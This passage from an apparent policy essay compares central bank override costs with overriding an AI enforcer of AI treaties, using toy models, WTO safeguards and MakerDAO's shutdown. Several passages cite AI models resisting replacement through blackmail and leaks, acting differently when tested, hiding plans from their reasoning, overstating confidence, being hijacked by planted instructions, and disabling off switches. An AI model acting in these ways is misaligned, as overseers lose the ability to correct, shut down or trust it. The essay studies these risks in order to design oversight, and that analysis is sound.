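They thought Argentina met the conditions in 1991, with its strongest budget in twenty years and a record trade surplus to absorb shocks. But they warned that governments tend to keep a fixed exchange rate for too long. Chile had fixed its peso at 39 to the dollar in 1979. By 1981 its real interest rates had reached 58 percent, mainly because people expected a devaluation. The government kept the rate fixed until June 1982, and output fell 14 percent that year. Rescuing banks and borrowers contributed to central bank losses that averaged 10 percent of GDP a year from 1982 to 1985.

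No statute had prevented Chile from devaluing earlier, since its central bank controlled the exchange rate throughout. Leaving the fixed rate was highly damaging because of foreign-currency debts and because the government had staked its reputation on the rate. Argentina might therefore have left its own fixed rate late even if its law had been easier to repeal.

### Weaker promises had already failed

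Argentina chose a drastic law because milder commitments had not worked. In 1967 the government fixed the exchange rate but had no legal duty to back the currency with foreign assets. It devalued in 1970, and inflation rose from 7 percent in 1969 to 35 percent in 1971. The Austral plan of 1985 fixed the rate again and added a promise not to print money to cover the deficit, but no strong legislation supported it. That plan and several weaker ones failed, and the country fell into hyperinflation at the end of the decade.

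Cukierman and colleagues observe that abandoning the plans of the 1980s reduced output much less than Chile's devaluation did. But each failure made the next promise harder to believe. A defender of the Convertibility Law can reasonably say that its predecessors failed because they were easy to abandon, and that the law gave Argentina a decade of nearly stable prices. The stronger budget of 1991 also helped stabilize prices, so the law's own contribution is uncertain.

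This defence justifies adopting the law more than keeping it unchanged for over a decade. The government could have loosened the link to the dollar in 1996 or 1997, when the economy was growing and fewer debts were in dollars. It had little reason to, because the arrangement was working and the IMF was publicly calling it essential to price stability and fundamentally viable.

The evaluation office proposes that the IMF adopt "stop-loss rules" at the start of a crisis, meaning criteria for deciding when a strategy has failed. If the criteria were public, investors might sell the currency as soon as the country came close to meeting them, but officials could more easily ignore secret ones. A promise to return to the old exchange rate, as countries made under the gold standard, would make selling less attractive, but few investors would have believed that promise from Argentina in 2001.

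## Where does the comparison with an AI enforcer hold, and where does it fail?

Argentina's Congress could have repealed the Convertibility Law at any time, however much damage that would have done. Some proposals for using AI to hold states to their promises would give nobody a comparable power of repeal, while others would give each state an off switch.

### Proposals for AI that keeps states to their word

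*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) listed several ways for people or AI systems to bind themselves. One was to hand a decision to a trusted third party or central authority, which AI research might make more effective. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that an AI agent, a system that acts on its own towards a goal, could itself be the commitment device. A government could have an agent carry out a promise with complicated conditions. People who wrote monetary rules could not list every case in advance, and an agent might ease that problem. But the paper warns that such commitments can leave people without recourse when the stakes are high, and can help with extortion as well as cooperation.

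Whoever runs an agent can usually also shut it down, so a government that regrets its promise can stop the agent before the agent keeps it. McCallum made much the same objection to central bank independence, and the reply is similar. The promise is worth something if shutting the agent down would hurt the government enough.

*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes that states deploy agents that obey their government except when an order would breach a particular treaty. If an official told a state's research agent to start an undeclared training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the agent would find the relevant article, interpret it, check any rulings on similar cases and estimate the risk that the run would breach the treaty. It would refuse if that risk were higher than the treaty allows.

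An off switch barely weakens this kind of promise, because an agent that is off cannot break the treaty either. The government would still need people, or an agent without the restriction, to do the forbidden work. Switching off an AI enforcer, by contrast, leaves nothing to stop a violator. Maas and Olasunkanmi briefly mention an arrangement closer to an enforcer, in which each party deploys separate agents at home to police private companies' AI systems.

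Maas and Olasunkanmi's proposal leaves considerable room for correction. They expect a state to remain able to halt its agents at a moment's notice. A human tribunal could settle disputes over what the treaty means and rule on hypothetical cases before they arise. The agents would follow its rulings, so they would not be tied forever to one text. But the parties might leave the treaty if the tribunal strayed too far from their wishes, and the proposal leaves open when a state should be able to withdraw.

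*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AI able to do every task as well as a human would make it possible to build institutions that are much harder to undo and that pursue a chosen goal for millions of years. For instance, rivals who agreed on a compromise could jointly design AI systems that embody it and arm those systems to enforce it. This is a claim about what would be feasible, and the paper warns that locking in bad values could be a catastrophe.

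An AI enforcer could guard against gradual changes in its goals by starting a fresh copy of the original system for each important decision, or by having many copies vote. These methods would keep it faithful to its founders but would also preserve the founders' mistakes. Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good to leave a few approved ways of changing course, such as democratic voting. In a settlement between rival states, someone would still have to decide who votes. Finnveden and colleagues also suggest that founders could make an institution stable for a few decades at first and extend the period later.

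Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, start from a different problem. If the United States seemed about to acquire overwhelming power through AI, its adversaries might attack first. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince those adversaries that it would not use that power to threaten their survival.

One of their options resembles an override cost. The United States would keep a large number of AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The United States could still change its mind, but everyone would know beforehand what it stood to lose. But a deposit large enough to deter a determined government may be too large for any government to accept. To remain a deterrent, the deposit would also have to grow as AI made the country richer, because a deposit worth 1 percent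 of a year's output would be worth only 0.1 percent after the economy had grown tenfold. And a country that had become powerful enough might take its chips back.

Another option is to build AI systems that cannot or will not help threaten other countries. Because AI systems help build their successors, each generation would also have to refuse to build a successor without the same restriction. Patell and Guest point out that this would probably suppress the ability to modify an AI's goals, which many researchers consider essential for preventing accidents. The restriction would be like a Convertibility Law that Congress had no power to repeal. Patell and Guest regard the idea as speculative and possibly undesirable even if it worked.

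### Matching the terms

Most parts of the central bank model have a counterpart in a treaty with an AI enforcer.

| Central bank | AI enforcer |
|---|---|
| Workers and firms sign wage contracts | Governments and companies decide whether to cheat |
| Surprise inflation | A penalty that the parties waive |
| Inflation bias | Lost deterrence: violations that occur because people expect waivers |
| Conservative central banker | An enforcer stricter than the parties will later wish |
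| Supply shock | A case that the treaty's drafters did not foresee |
| Cost of overruling the bank | Cost of setting aside the enforcer's decision |

Lost deterrence works much like the inflation bias. Suppose a company that is certain to be caught would gain 10 by cheating and face a penalty of 40 unless the parties waived it. The company will cheat if it thinks the chance of a waiver is above three in four.

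The comparison with a conservative central banker also holds well, because an enforcer stricter than the parties will be too harsh in some cases that nobody foresaw. During a pandemic, for example, a laboratory might exceed the training cap to design a vaccine. The parties would probably want to let it finish, just as the public wants more inflation in a slump, but a strict enforcer would be less lenient than they wanted.

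However, the temptation arises at different times. A government would like some surprise inflation every year, whereas treaty parties have nothing to waive until someone cheats or the enforcer makes a false accusation. In Lohmann's model, the best override cost is roughly what the government would gain by overruling the bank in an ordinary year. For an enforcer, the comparable figure is what the parties would gain by pardoning an ordinary violation.

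Rogoff's model has no close counterpart to a false accusation. His banker sees the slump correctly and does too little about it because she cares less about output than society does. An AI enforcer might have exactly the preferences the parties wanted and still punish someone who had done nothing wrong.

### A bias that may be hidden

A government knows roughly how much its central banker dislikes inflation, because she has usually given speeches, published research or voted on interest rates before. This knowledge is imperfect, and Mihov and Sibert's committee model assumes that the public can't tell hawks from doves. But a small mistake raises the expected loss only slightly. In the running example, a government that wanted a banker with a b of 0.51 and got one with 0.75 would have an expected loss of 3.40 instead of 3.25.

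A misaligned enforcer might fall outside this scale, because it could care about something that has little to do with the treaty, such as keeping its own authority, and behave well for as long as that served its purpose. Good behaviour in tests would be limited reassurance, because Maas and Olasunkanmi report that AI models have sometimes changed their behaviour when they recognised that they were being tested.

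The parties can use an override without knowing the enforcer's motives. In Lohmann's model, the government overrules the banker when it dislikes the result, whatever her reasons. But it has to see that the result is bad, and in the running example the override was useless when only the banker could see the shock. An enforcer that reads the meters in every data centre could leave the parties equally unable to judge the result. To avoid this, they would need their own access to the measurements, and people or other systems able to interpret them.

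Existing AI systems give treaty parties reason to want the power to override an AI enforcer. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that outsiders can hijack an AI agent by planting instructions in material it reads. They also cite research in which models broke clear prohibitions that conflicted with what the models took to be their main goals. None of these systems was enforcing a treaty, but an enforcer that exceeded its authority in this way would be using powers that no party had given it.

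### When the delegate sees the override coming

The central banker in Lohmann's model gives way just far enough to avoid an override, so the banker's wish to stay in charge helps the public. An AI enforcer with the same wish might also be able to misreport a case to hide an error, or make itself harder to switch off.

Central bankers have tried to protect their position by milder means than an AI enforcer might use. James Coyne took his dispute with the Canadian government to the press, and Forder suspected central banks of acting to preserve their independence. But Coyne could not stop Parliament from voting. An enforcer that controls the power supply to large data centres might be able to interfere with the override itself, particularly if it runs in one of those centres.

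Maas and Olasunkanmi cite tests in which leading AI models faced either a change in their goals or replacement by a newer version. Some resorted to blackmail or leaked sensitive information, often despite direct orders not to. These were models from 2025 or earlier, and what a model does in a test may not predict what it would do as an enforcer. Still, the tests make it unsafe to assume that an AI system would make concessions when threatened with an override.

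The parties do not need the AI enforcer to make concessions. Suppose the banker in the running example always chose zero inflation and ignored every threat. With an override cost of 0.56, the government would overrule her in each slump and boom and incur that cost each time. The expected loss would be 2.91, the same as with a banker who gives way.

An enforcer that was indifferent to being overruled could therefore serve the parties as well as one that tried to avoid it, as long as the override always worked. Unlike a central banker who always gives way before being overruled, it would also leave a record of overrides that the parties could use to learn where it goes wrong. But nobody yet knows how to design such an enforcer, and a guarantee that no one could modify its goals would make that harder.

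### Errors that an override cannot undo

A wrong interest rate does most of its damage over months. In Lohmann's model, the government sees the banker's choice and can replace it before it affects output, so the banker's error never does more harm than the override cost, c.

An AI enforcer could cut the power to a cluster within seconds. If a mistaken shutdown did one unit of harm per hour and the parties needed two days to agree on an override, the harm would reach 48 units before they could stop it, even if the override cost c were zero.

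This difference is one of degree, because monetary mistakes can also do damage within a day, as Turkey's dismissal of Naci Ağbal did. But a central bank that has set the wrong rate can usually change it at its next meeting and repair part of the damage. If an AI enforcer mistakenly disconnects a hospital's computers, reconnecting them cannot undo any deaths the outage caused.

Leniency can also have irreversible effects. If the enforcer wrongly lets a forbidden training run finish, someone may copy the resulting model to other countries, and no later penalty would undo that. A waiting period that protects innocent operators also gives violators time to finish training.

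The parties could ease this conflict by separating the enforcer's powers. The enforcer might pause a suspicious run at once and save its progress, while trade penalties waited until ministers had seen the evidence. A pause would still do harm if the cluster was doing urgent work, but much less than a permanent shutdown. Delaying the penalties would make them somewhat less credible, because a violator could hope that the ministers would relent.

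### Rival states with one enforcer

A national central bank answers to a single legislature. The legislators may disagree about inflation, but they govern the same country, and a bad interest rate harms all of it to some extent. An AI enforcer would answer to states that may be military rivals, and it might accuse any of them of breaking the treaty.

A state accused of cheating would want an override whether or not it was guilty. Its rivals might refuse one even if they knew the accusation was false, because the shutdown would hold back a competitor. The enforcer would deter no one if any single party could stop it, but if all had to agree, a rival could block the correction of an obvious mistake. Leaving the accused state out of the vote would stop it from protecting itself but would not change its rivals' motives.

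The European Central Bank is the closest precedent among central banks, since many countries share it and an interest rate that suits one may hurt another. But it sets the same rate for all of them, whereas an enforcer would usually penalise one party at a time. Its member countries are also allies in most other matters and have more to lose by leaving than two rivals with a single treaty between them.

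What a party would lose by overriding the enforcer would also differ between parties. A small country that defied the enforcer might lose access to foreign chips, while a superpower could make its own. These differences would change as some countries grew stronger, which is also why the value of chips on deposit abroad would decline in Patell and Guest's proposal. Patell and Guest also note that a government's intentions can change as it gains power or as new people take office. A penalty for leaving that seemed adequate at signing might therefore be too small ten years later to deter the party the others had most reason to fear.

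Rivals also have a motive to corrupt the enforcer. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* proposes that AI systems that cannot trust one another jointly build a more capable arbitrator to check their promises. If several systems watched the construction, no single one could easily bias the arbitrator in secret. States could build an enforcer in the same way, but they would also have to protect it afterwards.

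Maas and Olasunkanmi describe one way to influence an AI system from outside. A network of pro-Russian websites published as many as 10,000 articles a day, apparently to shape what chatbots learned. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims at least a third of the time. An enforcer that read only authenticated records and sealed meters would be harder to fool, but it might miss outside information showing that an unusual training run was harmless.

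### No daily price for credibility

Investors judge a central bank every trading day, and their response to each new law or threat shows in bond yields and interest-rate futures. A government that is weakening its central bank can see that response and stop.

These prices are an imperfect guide, since they also reflect growth, public debt and events abroad. But an AI enforcer would have no comparable guide, because nobody trades an asset whose value depends mainly on whether a treaty's penalties will be carried out. A prediction market could take bets on this, though a state with a large budget could move the odds to make the treaty look strong or weak.

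The parties can learn little from the number of detected violations. A year without any could mean that the penalties deter everyone or that the enforcer is missing the cheats. The parties could test its detection by secretly running forbidden jobs themselves, but this would not show whether they would let it punish an important ally, which is what a potential violator most wants to know.

The parties to an AI treaty might not discover that deterrence had failed until somebody cheated. Expectations of inflation, by contrast, show up in bond prices, surveys and wage demands, often before inflation itself rises. Without such warnings, the parties would also find it harder to adjust a badly chosen override cost by trial and error, as Flood and Isard thought governments might have to do.

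### Could an AI be the better delegate?

In some ways an AI system could be easier to trust than a central banker. Finnveden and colleagues argue that developers might one day design AI systems to pursue an intended goal more single-mindedly than people do, since most people also want things like status and survival. Developers could also test a system in many simulated emergencies, and perhaps read its thoughts directly.

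Treaty parties could test copies of an AI enforcer on thousands of invented violations and false alarms before giving it any power. A Senate committee can ask a central bank nominee what she would do in a slump, but it cannot test her in thousands of them. The parties could therefore choose how strict their enforcer should be more precisely than any government can when it chooses a central banker.

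An AI system also has no career to protect and no private life that an opponent could search for grounds to dismiss it. But governments could try to retrain it. If one party could do this easily and without the others noticing, a demanding override procedure would offer no protection.

Maas and Olasunkanmi consider whether states should insist on understanding how an AI system reaches its legal conclusions. People cannot read a judge's mind either, and they trust her partly because she decides similar cases in similar ways. On this view, the parties could test an enforcer until they were satisfied with its decisions, without fully understanding its reasoning. The usual reply is that judges share a biology and many concepts with the people who write the laws, so two people who agree on a thousand cases will probably agree on the next one. An AI system might have reached the same thousand answers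 by a method that fails on the next case.

The explanations that AI systems give can also be misleading. In experiments that Maas and Olasunkanmi describe, the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked AI models about customary international law, the rules that arise from what states do and accept as binding. The models described the correct method for identifying such a rule, but further questioning showed that they had instead done a general search of the literature, which included unsuitable sources. Training can make this worse, because models penalised for openly planning to misbehave have learned to leave the plan out of their written reasoning.

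Better tools might solve this, but rivals would also have to verify the system's promises. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* points out that this is not the same as interpreting its decisions, especially when someone has a reason to deceive. A system could make a hidden change elsewhere that affects its later behavior and still pass an inspection. The parties would also have to confirm that the system in operation was still the one they had inspected.

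Inspection could also help governments evade the enforcer. A central bank generally benefits when people can predict what it will do, because they can then plan around low inflation. An enforcer deters cheating by making its penalties predictable, but governments can cheat more easily if they can predict what it will detect. A government that could test a copy of the enforcer as often as it liked could keep adjusting a forbidden training run until the copy failed to notice it.

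Finnveden and colleagues accepted in 2023 that people knew less about predicting and controlling advanced AI than about other people. The tests that Maas and Olasunkanmi cite give little reason to think this had changed by 2025. If it did change, an AI enforcer's bias would be no harder to understand than a central banker's, and perhaps easier. But the parties would still be rivals who had to agree on an override before a mistaken shutdown did its damage.

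## How costly should it be to override an AI enforcer?

If a cheat's override looks the same as one by honest parties who think the enforcer has broken down, the treaty has to impose the same burden on both. That burden should be heavy enough to deter the cheat but not the honest parties. The simple arithmetic model below shows when such a burden exists. The model and its numbers are invented for illustration and are not a published result.

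### A floor and a ceiling

A state gains g by breaking the treaty, perhaps by secretly training a forbidden model. The enforcer catches it with probability q. The state then either accepts the sanction, S, or pays the override cost, c, to have the decision set aside, whichever is less. It keeps what it gained in both cases, so the treaty deters it only if

q × (the smaller of S and c) ≥ g

The sanction S and the override cost c must therefore both be at least g/q, which is 12.5 when g = 10 and q = 0.8. If overriding costs less than 12.5, a harsher sanction is useless. Raising c above S adds no deterrence, because the state would accept the sanction instead.

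Honest parties set the ceiling. Suppose they think the enforcer has malfunctioned with probability μ. If it has and they leave it on, they suffer harm M. If it is sound and they suspend it, they lose V, for instance because somebody cheats while it is off. They will override it only if

c ≤ μM − (1 − μ)V

With M = 200, V = 50 and μ = 0.3, suspending the enforcer avoids 60 in expected harm and gives up 35 in expected protection. The difference, 25, is the ceiling on c, and the floor is 12.5.

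American judges make a similar comparison when they decide whether to grant a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts until trial. In *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, Posner (1986) had to decide whether a maker of surgical staplers must keep supplying a distributor it had cut off. He wrote that a judge should grant the order only if the harm to the plaintiff from refusing it, multiplied by the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial, exceeds the harm to the defendant from granting it, multiplied by the plaintiff's chance of losing. To get the order, a plaintiff with a 40 percent chance of winning must therefore stand to lose more than one and a half times as much as the defendant. Posner did not want to force judges into a "quantitative straitjacket", and he admitted that they usually cannot put numbers on these harms. Treaty parties would have the same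 difficulty with M and V.

### Detection and diagnosis

Small changes in the numbers can leave no workable price at all.

| Chance of detection, q | Suspected chance of a fault, μ | Floor | Ceiling | Workable override cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 12.5 | 25 | 12.5 to 25 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 25 | 25 | Exactly 25 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 12.5 | 0 | None |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 75 | 12.5 to 75 |

In the second row, if detection got any worse, no override cost would both deter cheats and permit correction. Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to get harder because developers may need less computation to build dangerous systems, so more actors could break an agreement. They call the point at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point". A treaty might therefore start with a wide range of workable override costs and lose it within a few years, even if nobody changed the override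 procedure.

The temptation to cheat may also be much greater than 10. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models two powers that could gain an advantage in an AI race by defecting from an agreement, and warns that agreements based on verification alone could become unstable. If g were 100, the floor would be 125, and the parties would have to be 70 percent sure of a fault before an override at that level was worthwhile.

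Better diagnosis helps in a different way, by making μ more likely to be high when the enforcer is faulty and low when it is sound. Suppose an independent audit detects 90 percent of real faults and wrongly reports a fault in 10 percent of sound systems. Out of 100 cases with a μ of 0.3, 30 enforcers are faulty and 70 are sound, and the audit reports a fault in 27 of the faulty ones and 7 of the sound ones. After such a report, the chance of a fault is 27 in 34, or 79 percent, and the ceiling rises to about 149. After a clean report, the chance of a fault is under 5 percent, and the parties leave the enforcer on.

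The next table compares such an audit with changing c. The expected loss includes unprevented harm, lost protection and the override cost, assuming the audit's findings arrive before the harm occurs.

| Arrangement when μ = 0.3 | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| No audit, c = 25 | 60 |
| No audit, c = 12.5 | 47.5 |
| No audit, free override | 35 |
| Audit, c = 12.5 | 13.75 |

Moving c from the top of the workable range to the bottom reduces the loss by 12.5, and adding the audit reduces it by almost 34 more. The loss with the audit is lower even than with a free override, which would deter nobody. An audit that is right only 70 percent of the time, for both faulty and sound systems, would still reduce the loss to about 34.

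Improving detection helps most where detection is poor. Raising q from 0.4 to 0.8 lowers the floor from 25 to 12.5, so the parties can set the override cost half as high. Raising q from 0.8 to 1 lowers the floor only to 10. Treaty negotiators would therefore do better to spend their effort on meters, inspectors and auditors than on setting the exact override cost.

Nobody has built an audit this good. Patell and Guest list several technical problems that researchers must solve before countries can show each other that their AI systems have particular properties. If audits turn out to be little better than guesses, the first three rows again describe the parties' situation.

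### What the parties leave uncorrected

As with a central bank, the override cost is also the largest error that the parties agree to tolerate. Suppose c = 12.5 and the parties think there is a 24 percent chance that the enforcer is malfunctioning. Suspending it would gain them 10 on average, which is less than the override cost, so they leave it on. In 24 out of 100 such cases, they suffer the full harm of 200.

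The parties also leave small errors uncorrected, even when they are certain of them. An enforcer might misread a medical laboratory's workload every month and delay its research, with a harm of 10 each time. If each override covers only one decision, its burden of 12.5 exceeds the harm it prevents, so the parties never use it and the harm adds up to 120 in a year. If one override can suspend the faulty test behind all twelve decisions, they will use it. The parties should therefore be able to suspend a faulty test as well as override a single decision, though a broader override also gives a cheat more to gain.

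Parties can also leave the treaty if the penalty for an override is too high. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, study this choice in trade agreements, most of which let a government break its promises temporarily to protect an industry in trouble. In their model, two countries first bargain over a penalty for using this escape clause and then trade repeatedly, without knowing how hard their own industries will lobby in future. As in Flood and Isard's model, a government uses the clause only when the gain exceeds the penalty, and it returns to the agreement afterwards. But if the penalty exceeds the value of staying in the agreement, a government under heavy lobbying pressure leaves for good.

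This puts another upper limit on the override cost in the example. If a party values its future in the treaty at 18, it will leave rather than bear an override cost of 20, even though 20 lies between 12.5 and 25. The limit is lower for governments that care little about the future, so a cost that suits a stable government may drive out one that is about to lose office. Rosendorff and Milner also find that a moderate penalty needs no outside enforcer. A country pays it willingly to keep its reputation, and the institution only has to confirm the payment.

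They note that some arms control agreements, such as the SALT agreements on American and Soviet nuclear weapons, contain no such clause. An AI treaty may be more like these than like a trade agreement, because nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once others have copied it. An override of an AI enforcer should therefore correct a mistaken judgement without letting anyone exceed the training cap.

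### Keep the off switch easy to use

A treaty can deter overrides by penalizing governments that use them or by making them technically difficult. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* makes a similar distinction between "soft" commitments, which change the incentives for taking an action, and "hard" ones, which remove the action altogether. A treaty could make a government forfeit money or answer to its own parliament when it overrides the enforcer. It could also require the enforcer to run on hardware that nobody can switch off for thirty days. Either measure would discourage a government that wanted to cheat, but only the hardware lock could stop the parties from acting when they were certain of a disaster and willing to accept any penalty to end it.

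One automated financial system has used a purely material cost. MakerDAO issued Dai, a digital token meant to stay worth about a dollar, through programs that ran without a central operator. According to MakerDAO's *The Emergency Shutdown Process for Multi-Collateral Dai (MCD)*, holders of its voting token, MKR, could shut down the whole system by depositing 50,000 MKR, which the system destroyed at once. They could also shut it down by a vote. Sky's *Emergency Shutdown*, from the project's successor, gives malicious governance and critical bugs as reasons for using the deposit route, and now marks the shutdown module as deprecated.

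The cost of that shutdown moved with the price of MKR. At $500 a token it was $25 million, and at $2,000 it was $100 million. If news of a bug drove the price down, a shutdown became cheaper as more people came to suspect a fault, which is roughly in line with the model. But it also became cheaper for a saboteur. *Emergency Shutdown Module* describes a version with an adjustable threshold, which falls as holders destroy tokens and rises as the system creates more. Treaty parties would need a similar adjustment as their economies grew.

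Research on AI shutdown gives another reason to impose consequences on people who use an off switch rather than obstruct the switch itself. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once and bypass her off switch, propose the action and wait for her decision, or switch itself off. If she always judges correctly, it has no reason to disable the switch, because she will stop it only when stopping is better for her.

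Suppose the robot's action has a 60 percent chance of helping its user by 10 and a 40 percent chance of harming her by 10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting for her to decide whether to switch it off is worth 6 if she never makes a mistake, but only 3 if she chooses wrongly 30 percent of the time. If she is wrong more than 40 percent of the time, the robot serves her better by bypassing the switch. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child "a big red off switch".

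An enforcer that accepts overrides because they are evidence of its own mistakes would have little reason to accept one that governments made to protect an ally. A political or material cost would discourage such overrides, so the remaining ones would be better evidence of a real fault, and the enforcer would have more reason to accept them. This argument assumes that the enforcer shares the parties' goals, which a misaligned one might not. It is also weaker when the enforcer and the parties see different evidence. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that unequal information can give even a helpful system new reasons to disable its off switch. The parties therefore need physical control of the power supply, whatever they believe about the enforcer's motives.

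They also need it from the beginning. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) warns that by the time a system looks dangerous, it may be able to prevent people from shutting it down. The paper suggests making shutdown one of the system's own goals, but one that is hard to reach. A system of ordinary ability would do its work, while an unexpectedly powerful one would shut itself down. But a system with this goal might do something destructive to get itself shut down, or first build other systems to make sure it stayed off. If the system were a treaty enforcer, a cheat could also escape sanction by tricking it into shutting down.

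An off switch that is easy to use is also easier to use without authorization. A hacker or a single government could stop the enforcer without paying anything, so the switch has to verify who is using it. That check is also a technical obstacle, but a lawful user can pass it in minutes. Collecting the payment is harder, because a superpower may refuse to pay once it has used the switch. This is a reason to take the deposit beforehand, as MakerDAO did.

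### Charge less when the enforcer is at fault

If an audit can distinguish a faulty enforcer from a sound one, the override cost can depend on the audit's finding. In the example, making the override free after the audit reports a fault reduces the expected loss from 13.75 to 9.5. This reduction is modest compared with the effect of the audit itself, but a free override also lets the parties correct small errors they would otherwise tolerate.

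A state that cheats could benefit from the discount if the audit wrongly reported a fault. If this happens 10 percent of the time, the ordinary override cost has to rise from 12.5 to about 13.9 to keep cheating unprofitable, and the sanction has to be at least as high. If a state can arrange a favourable finding half the time, the override cost and the sanction both have to be at least 25. If it can always arrange one, no override cost will deter it. The discount therefore gives states a reason to bribe or pressure the auditor.

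World trade law already reduces the penalty in this way for a government with a genuine case. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Safeguards* lets a member restrict imports that seriously injure a domestic industry. The member should offer the exporting countries compensation, and if they cannot agree, those countries may respond with equivalent restrictions. But they may not do so for the first three years if imports have risen in absolute terms and the original restriction follows the agreement's rules.

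The weakness is that deciding whether the case was genuine takes time. The United States put safeguard tariffs of up to 30 percent on steel in March 2002. The WTO's appeal judges ruled against them in November 2003, and President George W. Bush lifted them that December, after about twenty-one months. Under an AI treaty, a state that kept an undeserved discount for that long could finish many forbidden training runs.

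A refundable deposit lets the parties override the enforcer before the audit is complete. Whoever overrides it pays the deposit and gets it back if the audit finds a fault. In Posner's case, the distributor had to post a $5 million bond, from which the supplier could claim damages if the injunction proved mistaken.

With the 90 percent audit and a deposit of 20, a cheat expects to lose 18 because it gets the deposit back only one time in ten. Honest parties with a μ of 0.3 expect to lose about 13 because the audit reports a fault, which returns their deposit, 34 percent of the time. Any deposit between about 13.9 and 38 works. This range is wider than the original 12.5 to 25 because honest parties expect to lose less of the deposit than a cheat does.

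Whether an override is worthwhile also depends on who bears its cost. If two equal parties share the benefit but only one bears the cost, that party's half of the benefit is at most 12.5, which equals the floor. With three parties, none would find it worthwhile to bear the cost alone. Treaty members could share the cost of a justified override, but each would still prefer to let another government take the political blame.

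The enforcer should not supply the estimate of its own reliability. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) studies AI systems that report their confidence and may act alone only if it is high enough. The paper proves that a system trained with rewards for both accuracy and independence will overstate its confidence in some cases. Suppose a system needs 80 percent confidence to act alone and its true chance of success is 70 percent. Under the paper's scoring rule, claiming 80 percent lowers its expected score by only 0.01, so it exaggerates if the reward for acting alone is larger than that. An experiment with 540 configurations supported the paper's predictions.

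Small exaggerations are hard to catch. The number of cases an overseer has to check grows with the inverse square of the exaggeration, so finding one half as large takes about four times as many cases, but an enforcer might judge only a few major violations a year. Lovén and colleagues propose separating roles as one remedy, which here would mean leaving the diagnosis to an outside auditor. Designers could also avoid rewarding the enforcer for independence. Scoring it on how rarely the parties had to step in might create that reward by accident.

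The parties are also poor judges of their own cases. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2005) examines trade agreements whose members privately know how much political pressure they are under. A government that wants to escape its obligations can therefore exaggerate its difficulties, and an accused state could likewise exaggerate the enforcer's supposed faults.

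### Reasons and an expiry date

An AI treaty could require published reasons for an override, as some central bank laws do. The Safeguards Agreement goes further by requiring a government to hold a public inquiry, where importers and exporters can answer each other's evidence, and then to publish its findings and reasoning on every relevant point.

Such openness would be riskier in an AI treaty, because a report explaining why the enforcer had wrongly flagged a training run would also reveal to other governments what the enforcer looks for. The WTO agreement lets companies keep confidential information out of the published report if they provide a public summary or explain why they cannot. An AI treaty could give the auditor all the evidence and publish only what is not confidential, though outsiders would have to trust the auditor about the evidence they could not see.

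An override should also lapse unless the parties renew it. WTO members may keep a safeguard for up to four years, and may extend it to a total of eight only if they find it is still necessary. If it lasts more than a year, they must relax it in stages. When it ends, they generally must wait as long as it lasted before imposing another on the same product, which stops a government from evading the time limit by reimposing the safeguard.

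A central bank that regains its powers after an override is usually as competent as it was before, but an AI enforcer suspended for a fault will still have it unless somebody has repaired it. Automatic return is therefore reasonable when a party only disagreed with the enforcer's judgement. When the auditor has confirmed a fault, the enforcer should have to pass a new test before returning. A state that wanted the enforcer to stay off could try to delay the test, so the treaty would need a deadline for it and a human-run replacement in the meantime.

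### Close the cheaper routes

Governments that could easily dismiss a central banker had no need to overrule her, and governments have widely used such easier routes in trade too. The WTO reports that they seldom used the original safeguard clause, and that some instead persuaded exporting countries to limit their exports of cars, steel and semiconductors. The Safeguards Agreement banned these "grey area" measures.

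A government can still legally impose antidumping duties, without owing compensation, if it finds that foreign companies are selling below a fair price. Rosendorff and Milner report that governments worldwide had used this rule more than 2,000 times since 1970. In the United States, industries brought 92 cases under the domestic safeguard law between 1975 and 1990, and only 13 won protection. Between 1994 and 1999, they filed 77 antidumping petitions. Some of those complaints were surely about real dumping, so the figures overstate how often industries used antidumping law as a substitute for safeguards.

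A state that wants to weaken an AI enforcer might delay repairs to its meters or underfund the auditor. If a broken meter costs the state only 3, charging 20 for a formal override won't deter it from weakening the enforcer. The parties could treat unexplained gaps in the data as overrides and charge for them. But meters also fail by accident, so an honest state with an unreliable power grid would be charged more often than a state that cheats carefully.

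Closing every informal route also removes some useful ones. Officials can often settle a false alarm with a phone call, and a treaty that treated each call as an attempted override would discourage them from reporting errors. A public record of every request to change the enforcer's data, software or staff would still allow such contacts and make abuse harder to hide.

### Halt quickly, change the mandate slowly

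The parties may want to stop one decision or change what the enforcer does in all future cases, and these two kinds of override should not be equally difficult. Bray (2026), in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate*, makes a related distinction about courts. A temporary order can keep a court's options open, or it can preview or speed up the final decision. These purposes require different skills from the judge, and wrongly predicting who will win undermines some of them more than others.

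A short, reversible halt needs much less evidence of a fault. Suppose that halting a sanction for three days while experts look at the data loses 2 if the enforcer is right, instead of 50. At a μ of 0.05, the parties gain about 8 by halting it, although they would never suspend the whole enforcer on such a weak suspicion. The halt can also cost much less than 12.5 without encouraging cheating, because a guilty state still faces the sanction after three days.

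This works only if the halt gives the accused nothing it can use. A suspicious training run that the enforcer has stopped should stay paused while the parties argue, but a hospital it has cut off should get its power back. The treaty would have to specify in advance which facilities stay shut and which are restored, though a cheat could then hide its training run in a hospital's data centre.

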